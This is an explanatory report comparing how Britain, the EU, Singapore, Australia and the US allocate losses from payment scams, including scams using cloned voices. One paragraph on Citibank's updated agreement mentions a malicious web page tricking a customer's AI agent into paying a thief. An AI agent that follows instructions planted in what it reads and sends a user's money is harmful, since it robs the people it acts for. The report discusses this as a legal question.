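The displacement of fraud to other payment methods looks more serious. Consumers' losses on payments to foreign accounts were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, at £21 million in the final year, then rose to £60 million in 2025. Most of the people Frontier interviewed thought fraudsters were moving at least some of their activity to other payment methods. But nobody knows how much of the increase the rule caused, and UK Finance's figures again reflect when providers closed the claims.

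Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose even more, from roughly £59 million to £153 million. But that growth began in the second quarter of 2023, before the regulator had finalised the rule, and partly reflects the wider growth of cryptocurrency. Most providers also included these payments in the data behind the 21 per cent fall, so counting them again as displacement would exaggerate the harm.

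A few providers admitted that the work on APP scams had taken resources away from fighting other types of fraud, while others said that their new systems helped against those too. The national totals do not suggest that other fraud was widely neglected. In 2025, losses from unauthorised payments fell by 5 per cent, and losses from thieves who got into online, mobile or telephone banking accounts fell by 27 per cent.

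Honest customers now face more delays and questions, mostly when they send money abroad or to a cryptocurrency exchange, or when the bank considers them vulnerable. Faster Payments has kept growing, so the extra checks have not driven away large numbers of people. Frontier also found no clear evidence that firms had left the market, though it had only a year of data. One provider's refund costs rose by the equivalent of 2.6 per cent of its revenue, and increases like that could eventually discourage small competitors.

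### Who still goes without a refund

Frontier estimates that providers refunded 54 per cent of losses before the rule and 65 per cent afterwards. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports 88 per cent for the 18 months to March 2026, when victims received £316 million. Its figure is higher because it excludes claims that providers reject as outside the rule or for another permitted reason. Providers accepted about 301,500 of about 438,300 claims as refundable, and they settled or rejected 82 per cent of claims within five business days.

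In UK Finance's data, by contrast, the overall share of APP losses returned to personal customers fell from 68 per cent in 2023 to 64 per cent in 2025. That total includes payments that the rule does not cover, and the mix of scams has changed. The share returned rose from 65 to 78 per cent for purchase scams and from 63 to 67 per cent for romance scams, but fell from 55 to 48 per cent for investment scams, where people lose the most money.

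A victim's chances of a refund also depend on her bank. Former signatories of the old code refunded between 48 and 94 per cent of their customers' losses after the rule began, while other providers refunded between 21 and 45 per cent. Some of this gap comes from how firms record scams and how many excluded payments their customers make. But firms also apply the same terms differently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had been careless, while others rejected none for that reason. Providers classed between 2 and 38 per cent of claimants as vulnerable. Firms outside the old code charged the excess in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent at former signatories.

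The £85,000 cap matters less than these differences because more than 99 per cent of refundable claims fall below it, and former signatories voluntarily refunded 37 per cent of the value of claims above it.

### What may change next

The rule's main terms have not changed since it began. In July 2026 the regulator proposed extending its order on payee-name checks past its expiry date of 1 November 2026 and applying it to more firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PSR publishes consultation on Specific Direction 17* (2026).

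UK Finance accepts that the refund rule has helped victims but argues that "it is not stopping the fraud". It wants technology and telecom companies, whose services fraudsters use to reach most victims, to contribute money and accept stronger duties to prevent scams. UK Finance and the consumer group Which? raised similar concerns in a joint letter to the government, although they represent opposite sides in refund disputes.

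The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. Any changes would follow within six months. The proposals will cover claims that providers cannot settle within 35 business days, and may include clearer guidance on customer caution and on transfers between a customer's own accounts. The regulator is also considering the 13-month deadline and the treatment of some investment scams. It plans to publish a report on the platforms and services that fraudsters most often use to find victims, and to consult on collecting this data every year.

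## Sharing liability with online platforms and telecom companies

A bank sees only the last step of most scams, the payment. Before that, the customer may have watched a fake advertisement, exchanged messages with a stranger for weeks or taken a call from a cloned voice. According to UK Finance, about 70 per cent of British authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases in 2024 started online and about 16 per cent on a phone network. Banks argue that the companies that carried those advertisements and calls should share the cost.

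The European Union has agreed a law that requires banks to refund victims of one kind of impersonation and sometimes lets them recover the money from an online platform. Singapore makes banks pay for certain phishing losses if they neglected listed precautions. If the bank took its precautions but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. Australia has passed a law that imposes duties on banks, phone companies and platforms and provides compensation for victims when a firm breaches them.

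### Who could stop the scam earlier

Suppose a fake investment advertisement deceives 500 people who use 50 different banks. Each bank sees about ten payments, which may look like ordinary transfers to a savings account. The platform is probably the least-cost avoider for this kind of scam, because it has the advertiser's payment details and could prevent most of the losses by removing one advertisement.

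A platform earns money from a scam advertisement and loses nothing when the scam succeeds. In November 2025 Reuters described internal documents in which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95 per cent certain of fraud, and charged higher rates to suspicious advertisers it did not ban. Meta called the revenue estimate rough and too broad.

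Phone companies can do less. They can block a call from abroad that falsely displays a local bank's number, but they can hardly detect a cloned voice calling from an ordinary mobile number unless they listen to the call. The bank is the only one of the three that can hold the payment. Each can therefore prevent some losses that the others cannot.

### Refunds for fake bank calls in the EU

Negotiators settled the final compromise text of the EU's new Payment Services Regulation in April 2026. The text appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026). Article 59 entitles a consumer to a refund if someone posing as her own payment provider, "using communication channels attributed to" that provider, manipulates her into making a payment.

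The victim must notify the provider without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The provider then has 15 business days to refund the full amount or justify a refusal. It can refuse only if it proves that she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Before refusing, it must ask for her account of events, and it cannot treat her silence as proof. These rules have no equivalent of Britain's £85,000 cap or £100 excess.

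Gross negligence means a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a PIN beside the card. The regulation's preamble lists circumstances to consider, including how new and complex the fraud was, whether the customer had fallen for the same trick before and whether she ignored a specific warning from her bank. A convincing deepfake should therefore help her case. But countries interpret gross negligence very differently, so the preamble encourages the European Banking Authority (EBA) to issue guidelines.

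Article 59 does not cover a fraudster who impersonates a relative or employer using a cloned voice or likeness. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) lists as examples a stranger who poses as a relative on WhatsApp and a fake police officer, courier or investment adviser. Payments to any of them still count as authorised under the general rules. The Arup fraud would also fall outside the article, both because the victim was a company and because the fraudsters impersonated its finance chief.

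Even some fake bank calls may fall outside the article. The preamble gives the bank's email address, telephone number, website and app as examples of its channels, and counts convincing copies of the website or app as channels too. A caller who clones a bank employee's voice but calls from an unknown mobile number may not be using any of these. If phone companies block faked bank numbers, fraudsters will have to use ordinary ones, and some of their victims could lose the right to a refund.

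The preamble defends the narrow scope by saying that refunding every fraud would be disproportionate, very costly for banks and likely to make customers less vigilant. In the first year of Britain's broader refund rule, consumers showed little sign of becoming less careful, though most had not heard of the rule. The preamble also says that courts should consider the conditions in which a customer gave her consent when they decide whether she authorised a payment. Someone deceived by an AI imitation of a relative might therefore persuade a court that she had not authorised hers, but she could hardly count on it.

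### When a bank's own lapse leads to a refund

Three other articles can lead to a refund no matter who the fraudster impersonated. They protect "the payer", so companies may be able to use them too.

- Under Article 65, the sending bank must suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If it has such reasons and lets the payment through, the payer does not bear the loss.
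- Under Article 69, the receiving bank must return the money if the reasons for suspicion are "clear and incontrovertible". If it doesn't, the payer again does not bear the loss.
- Under Article 83, both banks must monitor payments for fraud. The sending bank must refund the payer if it cannot show her that both did so.

In each case the payer loses this protection if she acted fraudulently, and the banks have to prove that they complied.

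Suppose a mother sends €8,000 to a mule account after a cloned voice convinces her that her son has been arrested. She would have a strong claim under Article 65 if other banks had already reported the account and her bank ignored the reports. Her claim would be weak if the payment was merely larger than usual, because an unusual payment is not in itself sufficient reason to suspect fraud. Nor is a mismatch in the payee-name check. For an instant transfer, the bank has about ten seconds to decide and no duty to contact her first.

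Article 65 can weaken a bank's incentive to improve its fraud detection. It penalises a bank whose software detects a likely fraud if its staff or systems then do nothing, while a bank whose software is too crude to raise a suspicion may escape the penalty. EBA technical standards should set a minimum for monitoring, but Article 83 requires only evidence that monitoring took place, which is easier to produce than evidence that it works.

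The regulation also requires banks to share data on suspected fraud with one another, which Britain has not yet made compulsory. Customers will be able to set their own spending limits. If a customer raises a limit through an app or by phone, the change will by default take effect after four hours, according to The Portugal Brief. The delay could give a victim time to reconsider, but only if the payment exceeds her existing limit.

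### What platforms and phone companies must do

When a fraud begins with something published online, Article 59a requires the bank to report that content to the service hosting it. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must set up dedicated channels for exchanging information with banks. They must also warn their users about new scams.

The same article requires providers of calls, emails and private messages to take measures against impersonation fraud, including faked caller numbers and email addresses. The legal definition of these providers includes messaging apps as well as phone companies. The preamble rules out indiscriminate monitoring of what people say or write, so a phone company could not meet this duty by running a deepfake detector on every call.

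Article 59b covers advertisements for regulated financial services, such as loans, investments and cryptocurrency trading. The largest platforms and search engines must ask the advertiser for proof of authorisation, such as a registration number, and refuse the advertisement if they do not get it. Before the advertisement runs, they must also make their best efforts to check the information, for example against official registers, as far as automated tools can do this proportionately.

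This check could stop a fraudster from using a deepfake of a celebrity to promote an invented fund. It would be weaker against one who copied the number of a real investment firm, unless the platform also checked that the firm had placed or approved the advertisement. The check does not apply to fake shops, romantic profiles, unpaid posts or smaller platforms. A fraudster could also advertise a free investment course and make the fraudulent offer later in a private chat.

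The European Commission will enforce Article 59b with its powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, which allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. On 3 December 2026, the Commission accused Meta, the largest advertising platform, of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

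### When a platform must repay a bank

Paragraph 1a of Article 78 sets out when platforms must pay. It builds on the Digital Services Act, which protects a hosting service from liability for users' illegal content if the service did not know about the content or removed it promptly once it knew. If a platform loses that protection and the content leads to certain fraudulent payments, the platform must compensate the payment provider for the amount the provider refunded.

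Suppose criminals advertise a copy of a bank's login page on a social network and use the stolen logins to make payments. Thirty customers lose €90,000 before the bank reports the advertisement. The network leaves it up for another week, and twenty more customers lose €60,000. The bank has to refund all €150,000 because the payments were unauthorised. It can recover at most about €60,000 from the network, unless it shows that the network knew about the advertisement earlier. The network could also argue that even a prompt response would have taken a few hours.

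Banks therefore have a reason to look for fraudulent advertisements and report them quickly, and platforms have a reason to respond. The provision gives platforms little reason to search for scams themselves, since they are liable only for those they know about. Banks will also have to prove which losses came from which advertisement, and customers may not remember where they first clicked.

A more serious limitation is that platforms repay only sums that banks refunded under Article 56, which covers unauthorised payments, or Article 59. If a customer sends €60,000 to a fake fund after watching a deepfake of a celebrity, her bank owes her nothing under either article, so the platform owes the bank nothing under Article 78, even if it ignored ten reports about the video. If the bank has to refund her under Article 65 because it ignored its own suspicions, it cannot recover that money under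 Article 78 either. Platform repayment is therefore unavailable for most investment scams, although platforms are unusually well placed to stop them. For these scams, the regulation relies on the advertising check and the threat of fines.

The regulation has no matching provision for phone companies. The preamble leaves banks' claims against them to national law, so a bank that refunds a customer after a call that faked the bank's number may recover the money in one country but not in another. Five years after the regulation enters into force, the Commission must review how well the duties on platforms and phone companies have worked and whether more measures are needed.

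Article 107 allows national governments to grant more favourable refund rights than the regulation does for authorised transfers "as referred to in Articles 57 and 59". It is unclear whether this would let a country extend refunds to victims of scammers posing as relatives or only improve the terms for people the regulation already covers. Either way, platforms would have to repay only sums due under the regulation's own articles.

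### When the regulation will apply

The regulation was not yet law in early December 2026. The European Parliament's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026) reproduces a letter about an early agreement at second reading, which the chair of the Parliament's economic committee sent in May to the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments. The Council has since adopted its position. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, says it voted 27 to 0 on 29 October, while The Portugal Brief dates the adoption to 5 November. The Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to hold its final vote on 14 December.

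Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which happens 20 days after publication. If the EU publishes it in January 2027, Article 59 and the duties on platforms will apply from about November 2028. The provisions on payee-name checks, including a refund when a bank fails to do one correctly, will apply six months later.

The regulation cannot have reduced any losses yet, but its effects should eventually be easier to study than Britain's early refund practices were. Payment providers will have to report how many fraudulent payments they refunded, how many refunds they refused and why. The EBA and the European Central Bank will publish the totals every year. If the reports break the totals down by country, they should show whether banks in one country call far more of their customers grossly negligent than banks elsewhere do.

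### Singapore's order of payment

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024. The central bank and the media and telecom regulator drew up a short list of duties for banks, larger electronic-wallet providers and mobile networks. When a covered scam occurs, the bank bears the full loss if it breached any of its duties. If the bank complied but the mobile network breached one of its duties, the network bears the full loss. If both complied, the customer bears it.

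The bank must block high-risk actions, such as adding a payee, for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token. It must also send real-time alerts and offer a reporting line and a "kill switch" that lets a customer freeze her account at any hour. Since June 2025 it has also had to watch for thieves rapidly emptying accounts. If an account held at least S$50,000 and more than half of the balance leaves within 24 hours, the bank must block or hold suspicious payments while it seeks the customer's confirmation or gives her time to object.

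Mobile networks must block text messages that display an organisation's name unless they come from an authorised intermediary, and must filter out any messages containing known malicious links.

Suppose a customer with S$60,000 in her account enters her login on a fake bank website, and the thief sends S$40,000 abroad that afternoon. If the bank did not hold the transfer, it repays all S$40,000, even if the mobile network also delivered a text it should have blocked. If the thief had taken only S$20,000, the rule on emptied accounts would not have applied. The bank might then have met all its duties, in which case the network would pay only if it had failed in one of its own.

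The framework is a negligence rule in which the regulators specify the required precautions in advance. Each firm therefore knows what it must do, but the framework gives it little reason to do more. The regulators put banks first in the order of liability because banks hold customers' money. This fixed order also weakens the networks' incentive to take care, because a careless network pays nothing whenever the bank has been careless too.

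The framework covers only phishing in which a victim enters her details on a fake website or app that impersonates a legitimate organisation with a connection to Singapore, and a thief then uses those details to make a payment. It excludes thefts that used malware, cases in which victims gave their details directly to a caller, and payments that victims authorised, such as those in investment and romance scams. Victims sent the money themselves in more than four fifths of the scams reported to Singapore's police in 2024.

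Singapore police reported total scam losses of about S$456 million in the first half of 2025, roughly an eighth less than a year earlier. This drop is weak evidence of the framework's effect, because most of the losses fell outside the framework and Singapore introduced several other measures around the same time. One of them, the Protection from Scams Act, has allowed the police since July 2025 to order banks to restrict the account of someone who seems about to pay a scammer and refuses to believe it is a scam. The Act deals with authorised payments by preventing them rather than by changing who bears the loss.

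Singapore leaves online platforms out of the order of payment and regulates them through a separate law on online crime. In September 2025 the police used that law to order Meta to act against accounts and advertisements that impersonated government officials on Facebook. Meta could be fined up to S$1 million if it failed to comply.

### Australia's duties and fines

Australia's Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It allows the government to impose a common set of duties on whole industries, starting with banks, phone companies, and social media, search advertising and direct messaging services. Each firm must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, respond to victims, report scam intelligence to the regulator and maintain proper internal policies. Separate codes will set out what these duties require of each industry.

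For the most serious breaches, a company faces a maximum fine of more than A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained or 30 per cent of its turnover during the breach, whichever is greatest. The fine does not depend on how much a particular victim lost or whether another firm was also careless, which is close to what Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa recommend.

A victim has no automatic right to a refund, but she can complain to the firms involved and then go to an outside dispute scheme. The government chose the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which already handles disputes with banks, as that scheme. If more than one firm broke its duties, they can each pay part of the compensation. She can also sue for damages. These routes let her seek compensation from a platform or phone company even when she authorised the payment, which neither the EU regulation nor the Singapore framework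 allows.

The victim will struggle to find out what went wrong, because she cannot know how many people had reported the advertisement she saw or whether the receiving bank already suspected the mule account. Consumer groups therefore wanted a British-style refund, which would pay the victim first and leave the firms to argue about how to split the cost.

Before these duties could apply to any firm, the government still had to designate the industries and write the codes. It published drafts for consultation in November 2025, with a phased start planned from July 2026. Reported scam losses had already fallen by about a quarter in 2024, to roughly A$2 billion, after the government set up a National Anti-Scam Centre and banks made voluntary commitments. Any later estimate of how much the framework reduced losses will have to account for that decline.

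### One cloned voice under three sets of rules

In the earlier example of the mother who hears her son's voice on the phone, the fraudster cloned the voice from a real video on a social network, called from an ordinary mobile number and persuaded her to send €8,000, or the local equivalent, through her banking app.

In the EU she would get no refund under Article 59, because nobody impersonated her bank. She would have to rely on a lapse by one of the banks or on more generous national law. The network that hosted the video would owe nothing, since the video was genuine and legal. Under Singapore's framework she would bear the whole loss because she authorised the payment. Under the Australian framework, once its duties applied, she could seek compensation from her bank, the receiving bank or the phone company, but would have to show that at least one of them had failed to take reasonable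 steps. In Britain she would normally get most or all of her money back, with the two banks splitting the cost.

A small change in the fraudster's script can change who pays.

| What the cloned voice does | EU regulation | Singapore framework | Australian framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poses as her son; she sends the money | She bears the loss, unless a bank failed in its duties | She bears the loss | Compensation if a firm failed in its duties |
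| Poses as her bank, showing its number; she sends the money | Her bank refunds her, unless she was grossly negligent | She bears the loss | Compensation if a firm failed in its duties |
| Poses as her bank and texts a link to a fake site; a thief uses her login to send the money | Her bank refunds her, unless she was grossly negligent | Bank pays if it breached a duty; otherwise the mobile network if it did; otherwise she does | Compensation if a firm failed in its duties; existing rules on unauthorised payments may also help |

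The voice clone could be equally convincing in all three versions. A fraudster trying to avoid a bank's strongest defences would probably choose the first, in which the bank has the least to lose under the European and Singaporean rules.

### The platforms' objections

Under the regulation, a platform pays only if it knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This largely avoids a problem raised by technology companies, which argue that liability for scams would force them to inspect everything their users post, something EU law forbids governments to require. The preamble also states that hosting services have no general duty to monitor content or look for fraud. The drawback is that banks or users must find many of the scam advertisements first.

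Platforms also argue that banks will take less care if they can pass on their losses. This has some merit, since Britain's equal split weakens each bank's incentive in the same way. But a European bank has to refund the customer first and then prove its case against the platform. It also bears the full cost of frauds that no platform hosted, so relying on recovering the money would be a considerable risk.

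The objection that liability would hurt honest advertisers is harder to answer. Platforms have a reason to remove too much, because they may have to pay if they leave up a fraudulent advertisement but lose little more than the fee if they wrongly remove a small lender's. The Digital Services Act lets users challenge such removals, but a business may lose weeks of sales before it wins. Australia strengthens the incentive to remove by protecting firms that block suspected scams in good faith for up to 28 days while they investigate.

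Finally, a platform may be only one of several services a fraudster used. A victim might see an advertisement on Facebook, talk to the fraudster on Telegram and pay from an account at one bank into an account at another. Singapore's fixed order simplifies such cases by ignoring platforms. The EU leaves the bank to prove that the content led to the payment. Australia's dispute scheme could ask every regulated firm for its records and divide the loss accordingly. That seems fairer, but for a loss of a few hundred dollars the inquiry could easily cost more than the sum in dispute.

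## American transfer law, which often leaves the loss with the payer

An American who is tricked by a cloned voice into sending money to a scammer usually has no right to a refund. If the scammer instead steals her password and sends the money himself, her bank generally has to repay her. A business has weaker protection and may bear the loss even when an intruder made the payment. American banks therefore have much less reason than British ones to stop customers from sending money to scammers.

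### Who sent the money

Regulation E, a federal rule, protects consumers from unauthorised transfers. In *Opinion and Order*, a federal court ruling against Citibank, Oetken (2025) quotes the statutory definition of such a transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority". The test is who started the transfer, whether or not someone lied to the customer.

The official commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief makes it with a card or code obtained from the customer by fraud, so a customer tricked into reading out a passcode is still protected. *Banks Say You Authorized It* (Thoelcke, 2026) explains that if she is instead tricked into moving $10,000 to a "safe" account herself, she can lose the whole sum.

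Banks may not always respect this distinction. Customers have complained to the CFPB that banks refused claims because the customer had supplied a PIN or text code, or had taken part in the transaction. Taking part can justify a refusal if the customer sent the money herself, but revealing a code to a thief does not. The complaints give only the customers' side, so they cannot establish how often banks wrongly refused claims.

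### Zelle

Zelle is a network for sending money between American bank accounts, usually within minutes. Seven large banks own its operator, Early Warning Services. In 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published figures from banks on 35,848 Zelle scam claims from 2021 and the first half of 2022. The banks refunded about a tenth of the claims, returning $2.9 million of the $25.9 million lost.

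Under pressure from Congress and regulators, the network changed its own rules in June 2023. Member banks now have to refund victims of certain impostors, such as callers posing as a bank or government agency. The operator later said that the rate of reported fraud and scams had fallen by nearly half in 2023, while the value of payments grew by 28 per cent. Liability may have led banks to prevent more fraud, but the refund rule applied for only half of that year and the network was adding other controls. The figures also don't show whether the fraud moved to other payment methods.

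The CFPB sued Zelle's operator, Early Warning, and three of its owner banks in December 2024, but it dropped the case in March 2025 and cannot sue again over the same claims. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, filed her own suit in August 2025, accusing Early Warning of enabling more than $1 billion in scams (Pape, 2026, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*).

James does not need to prove that the victims' payments were unauthorised, because she relies on state laws against fraud and deceptive business practices. She alleges that the operator advertised Zelle as safe while it knew of the scams and failed to adopt available safeguards. The operator argued that it only ran a network and was not responsible for other people's crimes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Justice Phaedra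 Perry-Bond let most of the case proceed on 20 July 2026 because it concerned the operator's own conduct. The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so she has not found that the operator broke the law.

Zelle's operator replied that fraud was very rare, that the suit was political and that it would appeal, according to a Chinese financial news report, CFi.CN's *纽约法官拒Zelle驳回欺诈诉讼 七大银行被追责* (2026). James's theory depends on what this company promised and neglected, so even a win would not give every deceived payer a right to a refund.

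### Consumer wire transfers and the Citibank case

Wire transfers carry larger sums, and banks have long treated them as outside Regulation E. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act excludes transfers that a bank makes for a consumer through a service not designed mainly for consumer transfers, such as the Federal Reserve's Fedwire. In January 2024 New York sued Citibank, arguing that this exclusion covers only the transfer between banks. On this view, the Act still protects a consumer when a thief orders a wire through her online account and the bank takes the money from her balance.

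The state's complaint describes thieves who entered customers' accounts, moved money from several accounts into one and wired it out. It alleges that Citibank told victims to visit a branch and sign a notarised statement before it would investigate, which gave the thieves more time. The complaint says Citibank then often used details from those statements to reject the claims. In January 2025, Judge Paul Oetken accepted New York's reading of the Act and refused to dismiss this part of the suit.

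If an intruder wires $60,000 from a consumer's account and she reports it the next day, she would lose at most $50 under Oetken's reading. Under the older view, state commercial law applies, and she could lose all of it if the bank had followed a reasonable security procedure. Oetken's ruling would not help her if the thief had persuaded her to order the wire herself.

Citibank appealed, arguing that a wire is one transfer from sender to recipient, and that New York's reading makes the exclusion pointless because payments between banks were never consumer transfers. Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers?* sets out two further arguments. Congress extended some of the Act's protections to certain foreign transfers in 2010, which would have been unnecessary if the Act already covered consumer wires, and federal regulators had for decades described such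 wires as outside the Act.

Oetken answered the second of these four arguments by saying that Congress may have wanted to exclude the bank-to-bank stage of a wire that a customer had requested in person. He also considered statements made long after 1978 weak evidence of what Congress meant then. The CFPB had supported New York's reading in 2024, according to its *New York v. Citibank, N.A.* Federal courts in South Carolina and Colorado have since followed Oetken's reasoning, but one in California rejected it in March 2026.

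The appeal judges "seemed responsive" to Citibank at the April 2026 hearing, according to *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (Perera, 2026). They had not ruled by early May, when Cozen O'Connor expected a decision later in the year (*Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies*, 2026).

The ruling could decide whether parts of Citibank's contract bind consumers. The bank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* makes customers responsible, as far as the law permits, for transfers in their name "whether or not authorized", provided the bank acted in good faith and followed the agreement. The Act overrides such terms, so the clause could bind customers only where the Act does not apply.

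Citibank updated the agreement in November 2026 to cover customers who let another company's AI agent use their accounts. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into paying a thief, it is unclear who initiated the payment. Regulation E generally treats a payment as authorised if the customer gave someone access to her account and that person misused it, unless she had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. Nobody knows whether courts would apply this rule to a hijacked AI agent. Lawyers expect litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

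### Business payments and "commercially reasonable" security

Regulation E does not protect business accounts. Every state has adopted a version of Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law, and that version generally determines who bears the loss on a business transfer. If an employee with authority sent the order, the company must pay. If an intruder sent it, the bank normally has to return the money, although there is an important exception.

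Under the exception, the company bears the loss if it and the bank had agreed on a security procedure for checking orders, the procedure was "commercially reasonable" and the bank followed it in good faith. A judge decides what was reasonable by considering the company's wishes, its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and the procedures that similar banks and customers use. The company can still recover if it proves that the intruder did not get in through its staff or a source it controlled, which is hard to prove after a phishing attack.

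*Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012) is the best-known case that a bank lost. In May 2009 thieves used stolen login details to send about $589,000 from the account of Patco, a building firm in Maine. The bank blocked or recovered all but about $345,000. Its software had given the payments unusually high risk scores, but nobody reviewed the payments or called Patco. The bank also asked security questions for every payment over $1, which gave malicious software frequent chances to record the answers. A federal appeals court held that the bank's security procedure as a whole was not commercially reasonable.

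In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), an intruder wired $440,000 to an account in Cyprus from a Missouri firm that handled property sales. The bank had offered "dual control", under which one employee enters a payment and another approves it. The firm had turned this down twice, partly because it sometimes had only one suitable employee in the office. Another federal appeals court decided the bank's procedure was reasonable and left the firm with the loss.

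Both courts put the loss on the party that failed to use an available precaution. This gives banks a reason to offer good controls and business customers a reason to accept them. But a bank that already does what comparable banks do has little reason to go further, a weakness Shavell identified in negligence rules. It can also protect itself by offering a control that many customers will refuse.

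Most states have adopted recent amendments to the model law that partly update the test. The amendments list call-backs and biometrics among possible security procedures, and specify that receiving an order from a known email address or telephone number does not by itself count as one. A bank that relied on voice recognition would still have to persuade a court that this was reasonable now that criminals can clone voices.

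### When the name and account number disagree

Under Article 4A, a receiving bank may pay the account whose number appears on an order even if the order names someone else, unless it knows the name and number do not match. It has no duty to compare them. The rule lets banks process payments by computer without having staff work out whether "J. Smith" and "Smith Building Supplies" are the same customer.

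In *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025), a hacker posing as a steel supplier emailed Studco, a metal fabricator, and told it to send payments to a new account. Quimbee's *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* reports that the email contained numerous errors and warning signs, but Studco did not question the change. Its payments named the supplier but went to an unrelated person's account at 1st Advantage, a credit union.

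The trial court awarded Studco more than $550,000 (Today's General Counsel, *Fourth Circuit Limited Bank Liability in Business Email Fraud*, 2025). The appeals court reversed that decision in March 2025. It held that liability required "actual knowledge" of the mismatch (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Fourth Circuit Holds UCC Article 4A Requires Beneficiary Banks' Actual Knowledge*, 2025). The court rejected a looser test under which the credit union would have been liable if it should have known (Hardy, Phillips and colleagues, *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge*, 2025).

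The credit union's software had flagged the mismatch, but no employee had seen the warning. *The More You Know Can Hurt You*, a commentary by the law firm Katten, discusses the case. An American bank may be liable if an employee reads the warning and the bank pays anyway, but not if nobody reads it. British and European banks, by contrast, must respond to payee-name checks before the customer sends the money.

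Better fraud detection could create a similar problem. Gilfix and Gicqueau, in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, warn that alerts and records of how staff handled them may become evidence of what a bank knew before it released a payment. That risk gives banks that have AI detection a reason to act on its alerts, but it may also discourage other banks from buying it.

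### One $2 million loss in three versions

Suppose $2 million goes from a company's account at First Bank to a criminal's account at Second Bank, and the criminal withdraws it before anyone notices.

In one version, an intruder steals a login and sends the order himself. If the agreed procedure was a password and a code, and a court considers this reasonable for payments of that size, the company loses the $2 million. But if First Bank had promised to call the company before any payment over $500,000 and did not, it would normally have to refund the full amount with interest.

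In another case, a clerk receives a call in the cloned voice of the finance chief and sends the money. Because the clerk had authority to make payments, the company bears the loss, however good its bank's security was. The company might have a claim if it had told the bank to require two approvals and the bank accepted the clerk's alone.

In the last case, the clerk believes he is paying a supplier and enters the supplier's real name with the criminal's account number. Second Bank pays by number without noticing the mismatch. The company bears the loss if First Bank had told it that banks may pay by number, and account agreements usually include this notice. If First Bank cannot prove that it gave the notice, it may have to bear the loss itself. If Second Bank knew of the mismatch, the company should get its money back, and Second Bank would have to pursue the criminal.

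| What happened | Who usually bears the $2 million | When a bank may bear it |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder sent the order | The company, if its bank followed a reasonable agreed procedure in good faith | The procedure was inadequate, or the bank skipped a step |
| A clerk sent it after a cloned call | The company | The bank ignored an agreed limit on the clerk's authority |
| The name and number did not match | The company, if its bank had warned it that banks may pay by number | The receiving bank knew of the mismatch, or the company's bank gave no warning |

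The company has a strong reason to protect itself. If it faces a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing $2 million to a call using a cloned voice, and a second approver would stop nine in ten such frauds, the approver is worth $1,800 a year. First Bank gains nothing from stopping the same fraud except keeping a customer, even though it may be the only party able to see that other customers have reported the criminal's account. Insurance might pay some of the company's loss, depending on the policy.

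### The PNC case

In June 2024 Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, received a fake bill for antivirus software. When he called to dispute it, criminals gained remote access to his computer and showed him a forged statement from his bank, PNC, that made it look as if they had refunded him $300,000 by mistake. A man posing as a PNC employee told him to correct the error by buying gold coins.

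Toutant (2026), in *PNC Bank Loses Bid for Release From Suit Over Fraud*, recounts what Maas alleges happened next. He went to a PNC branch and stayed on the phone with one of the criminals while an employee wired money to a coin dealer. The employee asked nothing about the purchase or the call and remarked that gold was a good investment. Maas handed the coins to a man who came to his house. The criminals then claimed to have made another mistake, and he repeated the process with a different employee at the branch. He lost $390,000, nearly all his savings.

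PNC argued that it owed him no duty of care and that Article 4A overrode his negligence claim. His lawyer replied that the bank had taken on a special duty of loyalty when its employee recommended gold. On 18 June 2026, Judge Aldo Russo agreed with the lawyer and refused to dismiss the suit, so the case can proceed to an exchange of evidence.

The decision may help other customers only if bank staff gave them similar advice. It also depended on a face-to-face meeting, which a customer using an app would not have. Better technology might not have helped. A payee-name check would have shown a match, because Maas meant to pay the dealer. A bank employee, however, could have asked who was on the phone. Even Britain's refund rule might not cover such a payment, because Maas received the gold he had paid for before the criminals took it.

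Courts have dismissed other deceived customers' suits at the stage Maas passed. A federal court in New York dismissed the claim of a 79-year-old man who sent seven wires totalling $1,511,700 to Hong Kong in 23 days, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. In June 2026 another judge there dismissed a suit accusing Citibank of ignoring warning signs in a romance scam that took nearly $4 million from the victim, according to Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*.

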